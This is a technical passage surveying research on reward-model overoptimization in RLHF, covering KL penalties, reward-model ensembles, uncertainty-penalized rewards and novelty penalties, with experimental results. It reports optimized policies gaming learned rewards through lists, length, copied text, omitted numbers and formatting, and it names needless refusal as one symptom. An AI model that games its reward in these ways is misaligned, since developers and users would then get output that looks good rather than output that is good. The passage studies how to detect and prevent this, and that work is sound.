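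Engineers also rarely compute these penalties exactly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses training in which the learned reward shifts as the policy changes and the system estimates the KL divergence from samples, with clipping. Clipping makes training steadier, but it can also limit the penalty for a single very improbable response, the kind that is most important to discourage.

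All these penalties measure distance from a reference policy, which may not match the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a KL penalty therefore discourages some responses that the reward model could judge accurately. Its method estimates which tokens could come next in that training data, gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. In the paper's tests, the reward model agreed with a stronger model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

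Dai and colleagues prove that the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. The method lets an AI move far from its reference policy in areas the preference data cover, so it is less cautious than a KL penalty about familiar things. But it checks individual tokens, so a plan for permanent bliss could pass if its words plausibly follow one another in the preference data, even if nobody who supplied the data had ever judged such a state.

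## Language-model experiments with ensembles of reward models

A KL penalty does not depend on how much evidence supports a reward model's score. Researchers therefore use ensembles of reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Testing whether this works requires comparing the learned scores with what people want. Human judgements of many thousands of responses are expensive, so most of the experiments use a large reward model in place of human judges.

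### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

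The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-*n* sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constant *a* sets the early gain and *b* the later loss. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, best-of-*n* sampling reaches its peak gold score of 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Beyond that point, sampling more responses lowers the gold score, and the gain is gone when *d* reaches 5. Halving *b* doubles both the peak score and the value of *d* at which it occurs. In the experiments, *b* shrank steadily as the proxy reward models grew, so larger ones could be optimized further before the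 gold score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, because the true reward would then keep rising with the proxy, as in Kwa and colleagues' light-tailed case. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to proxies going wrong outside their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

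In these runs, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, such as DPO. The "gold" measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to a human-written one. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

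More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They derive this from an idealized model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the initial policy is then at most

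$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With *p* at 1 and a generous *K*, 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) raises this ceiling by only 37%. The formula also implies that a developer should let *K* grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

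The proof relies on the fact that comparisons give no information about a response that appears in none of them, so the best estimate of its reward remains the average. This makes the response unattractive, but Jin and colleagues' pessimistic method goes further and gives it the lowest possible value. The theory does not account for the way real reward models generalize from one response to another. Its fit to the data is also weaker support than it looks, because for the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of the logarithm.

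### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose *k* reward models give a response the scores *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>k</sub>. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning these into a single reward:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{variance-penalized} = \text{mean} - \lambda\cdot\text{variance}$$

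The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the rules to three invented responses, with λ at 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disputed | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | −1 | 0.92 |
| Overrated by all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the disputed response above the ordinary one, while the two cautious rules rank the ordinary one higher. Choosing the ordinary response avoids a mistake if the fifth model is right, but passes over the better response if the other four are right. When all five models overrate a response by the same amount, the variance is zero and all three rules give it the same wrong score.

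Like worst-case planning in Lavaland, the worst-case rule requires the reward functions to share a zero point, which training on comparisons does not supply. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training objective that pushes the scores of the two responses in each comparison to sum to zero. This in effect sets zero at the score of a typical response to the prompt.

### Five reward models and noisy labels

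Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five proxies from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score and in the order of the training examples. In the main experiments, each proxy had 44 million parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion and the gold model had 7 billion. Human annotators often disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs, so in one version the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of them.

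Best-of-*n* sampling used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a divergence of about 8.4 nats. Without label noise, all three rules ended with a gold score about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model. With noise, the gain was about 75%, though the paper's abstract gives 70% as the largest improvement. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization with or without noise. The mean showed overoptimization when the labels were noisy, since one model's large overestimate can raise the average.

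Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point, and the cautious rules reduced overoptimization there without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 20 times larger, at 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. The ensemble thus let the policy move further from its reference before the gold score fell. The advantage persisted with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, almost as large as the policy.

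This is a fairer test of caution than Lavaland, because the gold score drops if a rule rejects good responses as well as bad ones. A rule that rejected everything unusual would have gained little over the initial policy. So on average, the caution did more good than harm, at least as measured by the gold model.

### Different pretraining runs

The five models in that experiment shared the same pretraining. To test whether this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs. They compared ensembles of five models from the same run with ensembles of five models from different runs. The pretraining runs used the same method and the same collection of web text, but different random samples of it.

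The researchers used each reward to pick the best of several summaries. They then used a larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, to judge that summary against one from the policy before optimization.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90% |

The ensemble with varied pretraining lost about a third fewer comparisons than a single model. When a model chose a summary, models from the same pretraining run also tended to score it highly, while those from other runs scored it much lower. Models with the same pretraining therefore make many of the same mistakes, so an ensemble of them underestimates uncertainty.

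These win rates are for the mean. The choice of rule made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller reward models on the summarization task, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum was worse overall.

Under reinforcement learning, the judge's score eventually fell for many of the single models and for many ensembles with shared pretraining. For ensembles with varied pretraining, it fell only when the members were the smallest models, with 220 million parameters. Ensembles also scored better under a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data. Its scores showed more overoptimization than the first judge's. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models probably shares some of their errors and so fails to penalize them.

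### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific ways the optimized policies had drifted from the training data. In the helpful-assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data were lists, so there was no evidence in the data that people favoured them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summarization task, the policy trained against the ensemble doubled the length of its summaries and copied passages about twice as long from the original post, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

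In each case, the ensemble's members had been pretrained differently, and they agreed that these changes were improvements. They could agree because disagreement depends on which functions the training runs produce, and these may be a small fraction of the functions the data allow.

Suppose five reward models learn from comparisons between answers of 50 to 150 words that longer is better, and that an extra 100 words is worth 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1 points. If all five extend the trend in a straight line, an answer with 1,000 extra words gains 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 points. The spread is ten times as large as it was for 100 words, but the worst case is still a gain of 9, and the variance-penalized gain with λ at 0.5 is 9.8. A reward function that rises with length up to 200 words and then falls would fit the comparisons just as well. None of the five models represents it, because they share an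 architecture and a training method that favour the simpler trend.

Inverse reward design starts with a family of reward functions specified in advance and avoids this failure by keeping every one that is plausible given the designer's choices. An ensemble is not guaranteed to include all the plausible reward functions. If its members have learned from ordinary life that happier is better, they may all predict that permanent bliss is excellent, and the small spread in their scores will look like confidence.

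Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two categories but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization pushes the policy away from that boundary, towards responses that every member of the ensemble rates highly. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent the shift away from the training data, as novelty detectors do.

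Varied pretraining also can't remove systematic errors in the labels, such as a preference for confident answers, because every member learns from the same labels.

The ensemble in that comparison used the mean of its members' rewards, so the evidence on lists leaves open whether a worst-case rule would have worked better. When the researchers trained policies on the five members separately, the share of lists rose to about half for three of them. If the other two members rewarded lists less, taking the lowest reward might have restrained the habit.

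### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-*n* sampling, and also in reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce overoptimization but leave important failures in place. Both studies found that ensembles beat single models, but they disagree about how much of the problem remains.

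The labels are part of the explanation. In the first study, a gold model produced the labels and the researchers added random errors. Random errors have no pattern that all five models will necessarily learn, and an ensemble works well against errors that differ from model to model. Human labels also contain systematic tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which every model in the ensemble can learn and exaggerate.

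The two studies also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold score, which can't reveal a bad habit that the gold model rates highly. Eisenstein and colleagues found such habits by examining the responses and counting lists, words and numbers. They also trained each policy almost to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues tracked policies over a fixed number of training steps. Longer training gives a policy more chances to find errors that all the ensemble members share.

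The second study's conclusion seems the better guide for unfamiliar states. The first study shows how well ensembles handle errors that vary between models, but models are most likely to share errors on states far outside the data. Comparing the studies is less useful for choosing a rule, because they differed in many other ways.

### One formula for the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, June 2026) showed that the three rules are versions of one formula. The paper contains no experiments.

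Suppose a response might have any of several rewards *r*<sub>i</sub>, with probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub>. With five reward models, each score could have a probability of one fifth. An imaginary adversary replaces these with other probabilities *q*<sub>i</sub> to make the average reward as low as possible, but must pay β for each nat of KL divergence from the original probabilities. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

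$$\tilde r = \min_q\left[\sum_i q_i r_i + \beta\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right]$$

To solve this, define the tilted probabilities

$$q_i^* = \frac{p_i\,e^{-r_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_i p_i\,e^{-r_i/\beta}$$

which shift weight towards low rewards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r_i = -\beta\ln(q_i^*/p_i) - \beta\ln Z$. If we put this into the expression in square brackets, the terms in *p*<sub>i</sub> cancel, and what remains is

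$$-\beta\ln Z + \beta\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{q_i^*}$$

The sum is the KL divergence between *q* and *q*\*, which is never negative and is zero when the two are equal. The adversary therefore chooses *q*\*, and since *Z* is the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$,

$$\tilde r = -\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change the probabilities, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become almost free, all the weight moves to the lowest reward, and the formula gives the worst case. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is $e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and so

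$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance-penalized rule with λ equal to 1/(2β). Choosing among the rules therefore means choosing a distribution for the possible rewards and the strength of the adversary to guard against.

The normal version can go badly wrong on a small ensemble. For the disputed response, with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, the two formulas give:

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
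|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −4.2 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 |

The exact formula never falls below −1, the lowest score that any model gave. The variance penalty grows without bound as β shrinks, even though the five scores stay the same. A normal distribution has a tail that extends below every observed score, and at small β the adversary puts its weight on that tail. If the five scores are all the possibilities, nothing justifies a value of −10.6. If they are a sample from a wider range, a value below the minimum could be reasonable, but its size depends on the assumed shape of an unobserved tail.

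Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the KL penalty's weight, so that developers need not tune λ separately. They acknowledge that the two quantities serve different purposes and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues' experiments used a KL weight of 0.01, which would make λ 50, but a λ of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-*n* runs. With λ at 50, the disputed response would score about −126. The two values of λ come from different optimization methods, but they are far enough apart that the default needs testing.

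Estimating the variance is also difficult. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimate is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because estimates of the distribution's finer features would be even less accurate. They stress that a penalty is useful only if the variance tracks real uncertainty. If all five models score a response at 3, the exact formula gives 3 for any β.

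The same paper derives the opposite formula, $+\beta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, from a Bayesian argument. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the policy averages that multiplier over the uncertainty in *r*, the uncertainty makes the response more likely. With β at 1, the disputed response would have an effective reward of 2.78, above its mean of 2.2. The mathematics alone therefore does not favour caution. The cautious formula comes from choosing to guard against an adversary, which makes sense when optimization selects for the reward model's mistakes. That choice is harder to justify for an option that somebody proposed for reasons independent of the reward model.

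### Cheaper ensembles and recent comparisons

An ensemble of large reward models takes a lot of memory, and pretraining each member separately takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Several teams have therefore tried to get useful disagreement from models that share most of their parameters.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble of five reward models built with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained model's weights fixed and trains small matrices that adjust them. At first the members were too alike. Their disagreement rose quickly as the policy began to move away from its reference and then changed little, so it couldn't distinguish good responses from those of an overoptimized policy. After the researchers added a training term that rewards differences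 among the matrices, disagreement grew gradually as optimization went on.

Making the ensemble's members more varied wasn't enough, because a policy trained on their mean reward still overoptimized in the summarization task. When the researchers subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the reward, the gold score no longer collapsed. The policy's proxy score was also lower, perhaps because the penalty discouraged unfamiliar responses whether they were good or bad. The researchers list as a limitation that the method can be too cautious about good responses close to the training data. If the penalty can suppress good answers to everyday questions, it could certainly suppress a good state that no data cover.

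*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble whose members share even more of the network. One language model computes a set of features from each response, three separate linear layers turn those features into three scores, and the lowest score becomes the reward. The policy reached gold scores similar to those from three complete reward models, with less memory and training time. The proxies had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion. However, because all three scores depend on the same features, no final layer can distinguish a new kind of response from a familiar one if the features make them look the same. Similarly, a robot in Lavaland could not avoid lava that its classifier had labelled as a target.

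In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported that disagreement among scores from shared models was only weakly related to the reward model's errors in summarization. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that their own later results were better because their prompts were more varied.

In the most recent comparison, *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts" and trained these on preference data as a reward model. One expert responded to every input and the others to different ones. Fu and Xue then merged the experts into a single model by averaging their weights, and compared it with ensembles of four separately trained reward models under each of the three rules. In reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 0.01, the better versions of the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than any of the ensembles. The merged model's gold score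 still declined after its peak, so merging didn't eliminate overoptimization either. Merging also leaves only one score, so there is no disagreement to serve as a warning.

The reward models in this comparison were weak. On a public test of helpful responses, where guessing would score 50%, a single model picked the preferred response 44.6% of the time, the ensembles about 55%, and the best merged model 57.6%. With models this inaccurate, much of the benefit may come from correcting ordinary mistakes. The ranking of methods might be quite different for reward models that already judge familiar responses well.

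### Small models and synthetic judges

The reward models in these ensembles had at most 7 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 4 billion. Larger models might share fewer errors because they represent more of what people care about, or they might share more if developers build them from the same few pretrained models and preference datasets. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the gap between models from different pretraining runs did not disappear as size increased, but their largest ensemble members had only 3 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues used a stronger judge, a gold model with 70 billion parameters, but they tested single proxies and left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

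The main results also depend on automated judges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the difference between the labels and what people intend, for instance when annotators choose a response that only appears to do what they want. They also warn that errors may be correlated across reward models, in which case a synthetic experiment would make optimization look safer than it is.

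This problem is most serious for unfamiliar responses. A gold model, like the proxies, has learned from a limited set of human judgements, so its score for a response unlike any in its training data is an extrapolation. When an ensemble and a gold model agree about such a response, they may both be overrating it, or both underrating something that people would have valued.

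## Language-model experiments that measure distance from the training data

An ensemble of reward models flags a response only when the models disagree, but they often make the same errors on unfamiliar responses. Another approach penalizes responses that are unlike the training data, regardless of how the reward models score them. This distance penalty is large only for unusual kinds of responses, whereas a KL penalty can also be large for an ordinary answer in slightly different words.

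To measure distance, researchers need to represent each response as a list of numbers. They usually use the features that the reward model computes just before its last layer, which converts them into a score. The results depend heavily on which features they use.

### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

Random network distillation gives an agent a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. One network learns to imitate the output of a second, fixed network on the states the agent visits. The imitation is accurate on similar states and poor elsewhere, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used this error as a penalty instead of a bonus, in best-of-*n* sampling.

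They freeze the reward model and record the output of its tenth layer, *T*(*x*, *y*), for a prompt *x* and response *y*. They then train a second network, *P*, to predict that output for typical responses, which are up to 5,000 answers that the language model itself wrote to practice problems. For a new problem, the system returns whichever of the *n* responses has the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

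where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The practice answers stand in for the reward model's own training data, which the method never examines.

Yu and colleagues tested a language model with 3 billion parameters on problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (other kinds of reasoning). The practice problems all came from GSM8K. Every problem has a known answer, so the true reward is whether the selected response is correct, and no larger reward model is needed to judge it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of *n* and at *n* = 512.

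| Problems | Selected by | Peak | *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| | Reward with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | Reward alone | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| | Reward with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward alone | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| | Reward with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

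On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and accuracy at *n* = 512 by 9.6 points. The paper also reports a 15.5% gain, which is the relative increase from accuracy at *n* = 512 without the penalty to peak accuracy with it. Accuracy with the penalty still fell slightly after the peak, so the penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

On the two less familiar sets of problems, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical response worked best. The reward model was evidently unreliable there, since the responses it chose on BigBench-Hard were almost always wrong at *n* = 512. A penalty on novelty can look very effective when it is correcting such an inaccurate score.

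Some of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from formatting. Responses were supposed to give the final answer after a row of hash signs, and Yu and colleagues note that many responses to easy problems were correct but not always in the right format. In one problem, Mandy owes $100 at 2% interest a month and repays it after three months. The reward model gave a high score to a response that treated the rate as annual, also made an arithmetic mistake, and answered $105 without the hash signs. It gave a low score to a correctly formatted response with the right answer, $106. The penalty favoured the second response because it looked more like the practice answers.

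### Outliers in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model whose features are meant to make bad responses stand out. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from those. For a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l*, training maximizes

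$$\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}} \;-\; \beta\,(K_w + K_l)$$

The first term is the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice. InfoRM represents each response as a normal distribution over possible feature values, and *K* is the KL divergence between that distribution and a standard normal distribution that is the same for every response. Training therefore penalizes keeping any information about a response, and tends to keep only what helps predict preferences. This is called an information bottleneck.

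Miao and colleagues then collect responses from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and compute the average μ of their features and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The distance of a new response with features *s* is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

*D* is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to departures in directions where ordinary responses vary little. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward is the InfoRM score minus γ*D*. A γ of 0.1 worked best.

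Distance from the training data can flag a case even when every reward model in an ensemble agrees on it. For example, suppose five reward models describe a person's life by two features, happiness and pursuit of goals, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the data the two have a correlation of 0.9, so happy people are nearly always pursuing goals. All five models have learned to score a life by its happiness alone, because that predicted people's choices well enough.

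| | Happy and striving | Happy and idle |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 2 | 2 |
| Pursuit of goals | 2 | −2 |
| Score from each of the five models | 2 | 2 |
| Straight-line distance from the average | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Score minus 0.1 × Mahalanobis distance | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The models agree exactly about both lives, so an ensemble penalty would be zero. Straight-line distance doesn't separate them either, because each feature is equally far from its average in both lives. Only the combination of great happiness with little striving is new, and the Mahalanobis distance detects it. A penalty based on that distance would be the same whether or not the five models were wrong to ignore striving.

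Miao and colleagues tested whether real outliers were bad responses by asking GPT-4 to look for three known signs of overoptimization: repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses GPT-4 flagged lay much further from the average than the others. These outliers came from policies optimized for high reward, so they are not a representative sample of unfamiliar responses in general.

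The clearest test of the penalty compares InfoRM with and without it. On prompts that test whether a model avoids harm, GPT-4 preferred the response of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty 39.2% of the time, preferred the response of the model trained without it 16.3% of the time, and judged the rest ties. On prompts that test helpfulness, where plain InfoRM already showed no obvious overoptimization, the margin was only 28.2% to 24.2%. The penalty's advantage over a KL penalty on these helpfulness prompts was much larger, at 57.0% to 13.0%, which supports the idea that a KL penalty prevents some harmless improvements.

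### Confidence widths from the last layer

Miao and colleagues also argue that their penalty is a form of pessimism. If the compared responses come from the language model before reinforcement learning, and the two responses in each pair vary independently, then comparisons give little information about directions in which responses vary little. Distance from ordinary responses then measures uncertainty about the reward weights, as in Zhu and colleagues' method. Independence is doubtful, since both responses answer the same prompt.

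An earlier method works from the preference data directly. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, start with an ordinary reward model and take the features *e* that enter its last layer. They combine the features of all the responses in the preference data into a matrix *M*, and use it to calculate a width *U* for each new response:

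$$M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top, \qquad U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}$$

Here λ is a small constant that makes *M* invertible, and *b* sets how cautious the method is. The width estimates how far off the score could be because of errors in the last layer's weights. If there is one feature, λ is 1, and the data contain 10,000 responses that each have a feature value of 1, then a new response with the same value has a width of about 0.01*b*, and one with a value of 10 has a width of about 0.1*b*. If the feature had been zero throughout the data, a value of 1 would give a width of *b*. With *n* responses in the data, the width shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, like the penalties in offline reinforcement learning.

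Zhang and colleagues' matrix counts how often a feature appeared, not how often a comparison tested it. Suppose the feature is politeness and all 10,000 responses, in 5,000 pairs, were polite. No annotator chose between a polite and a rude answer, so the data contain no evidence about how much politeness is worth. Zhu and colleagues' matrix uses the difference between the two responses in each pair, so it would leave the weight on politeness as uncertain as before, while Zhang and colleagues' matrix would assign it low uncertainty. A rude response with a value of −1 would get the same narrow width as a polite one, because the formula ignores the sign.

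In practice the width was still a useful warning. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model with 7 billion parameters and used a gold model with 13 billion as the true reward. The width grew as the two models' scores moved apart. Disagreement among three reward models of 3 billion parameters each, which together are slightly larger than the single model, tracked the gap less well. On Reddit summaries the disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five such models did not help.

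They also trained reward models on human preferences and tested the width as a plain penalty. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted whenever the two verdicts differed or the result was a tie. On 100 Reddit posts, the policy trained with the penalty beat one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in 50 comparisons and lost in 30. On 200 conversations it won 67 and lost 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

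Zhang and colleagues' full method, AdvPO, finds the one set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy's average response, which they prove is less pessimistic than finding the worst weights for each response separately. AdvPO beat the plain penalty by 67 to 30 on the Reddit posts. But AdvPO also trained with reference responses, which the plain penalty did not use, so the reduced pessimism may not explain the whole gain.

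### When the features hide what is new

In the two-feature example, an information bottleneck could well drop the pursuit of goals from the compressed representation, because that feature added almost nothing to the prediction of people's choices. Both lives would then have a single feature, happiness, with a value of 2, and would be the same distance from the average. Distance in the compressed representation may therefore fail to reflect how unusual an idle, blissful life is. A correct answer can also look novel only because its format is unusual.

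The choice of features made a large difference to accuracy. When Yu and colleagues gave the penalty 80% of the total weight, accuracy on GSM8K at *n* = 512 was 81.0% with features from the reward model and 74.9% with features from a random network. Deeper features worked better. In a trial on 100 problems, accuracy at the largest *n* was 77% with features from the first two layers of the reward model and 84% with features from the first ten.

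Predicting the features more accurately did not help. One group of predictors had about half the training error of another but gave lower accuracy at *n* = 512 (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the better predictors could also reconstruct the features of unfamiliar responses, so their error no longer indicated novelty.

Miao and colleagues also found that whether distance identifies bad responses depends on the distance measure and the representation. In InfoRM's representation, the Mahalanobis distance separated bad responses from ordinary ones, but straight-line distance and the angle between feature vectors did not. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers were not reliably bad responses, so they restrict their penalty to InfoRM.

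This is a problem for states that nobody has judged. If a feature never differed between the compared options, the comparisons cannot show whether it is irrelevant to people or merely untested, and the bottleneck favors discarding it in either case. Compression that removes an accidental preference for long answers could therefore also remove the feature that would have marked a state as new. Zhang and colleagues' theory allows for errors in the features by adding a constant to the width. The constant is the same for every response, so their method leaves it out, and including it would not help identify an unfamiliar response.

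### How often good outputs are lost

None of the three papers reports how often its penalty rejects a good response; they report only the net effect. On 1,000 problems like those in GSM8K, a rise in accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% means 96 more correct answers. The penalty might have corrected 96 mistakes and introduced none, or corrected 200 and introduced 104 new ones.

The GSM8K test may also not show some losses. The discussion of formatting suggests that the scoring counted correct answers in the wrong format as errors. If so, rejecting such an answer did not lower the score, even though the answer would have been useful to a person who wanted the solution.

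Miao and colleagues set a false-alarm rate for a related warning signal, the share of a policy's responses that are outliers. They count a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of ordinary responses would be that far from the average. They chose the 1% threshold themselves, and applying it assumes that the features of ordinary responses follow a normal distribution. To improve the fit, they first remove the most extreme ordinary responses, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher. Even if the 1% rate were accurate for ordinary responses, the rate for good but unfamiliar ones could be very different.

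The AdvPO results hint that caution can make a policy's outputs worse. Zhang and colleagues added reference responses, which annotators had preferred, to stop the method from becoming too pessimistic. AdvPO with these references beat AdvPO without them by 74 to 17 on the Reddit posts. The version without them may have lost because it avoided good summaries, but the references also gave the other version examples of good summaries to move towards.

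The proof that accompanies Yu and colleagues' method excludes such losses by assumption. It treats each response as a list of normally distributed numbers and divides the directions in which responses can vary into familiar and unfamiliar ones. It assumes that the learned reward is exactly right in the familiar directions and that the true reward does not depend on the unfamiliar ones. Under these and some technical conditions, the penalized choice beats ordinary best-of-*n* sampling by a margin that grows at least as fast as the square root of ln *n*. If permanence were an unfamiliar direction, the proof would assume that it makes no difference to the value of a happy life, so ignoring it could not be a mistake.

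## What production training of language models shows

Companies that train language models for public use also have to decide how far to trust a learned reward. Their published recipes look quite different from the experiments above. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant research method for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, but the recipes below mostly rely on rewards that a program can check and, where no check exists, on short training.

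Published reports are an incomplete record of how companies train language models, so a company may use a method that its reports do not mention. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University complain that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key details of how they trained their reasoning models. The researchers' first run with DeepSeek's algorithm scored 30 points on AIME, an American mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same base model. DeepSeek later released further documents with the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) in *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

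### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed rule. In *DAPO*, a response receives 1 if its final answer matches the known solution and −1 otherwise. In *Magistral* (2025), the paper on Mistral's first reasoning model, a response receives 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.9 if its answer is right or its code passes the tests. Tests can miss bugs, but a rule that compares two numbers is equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar solutions because its accuracy does not depend on training data.

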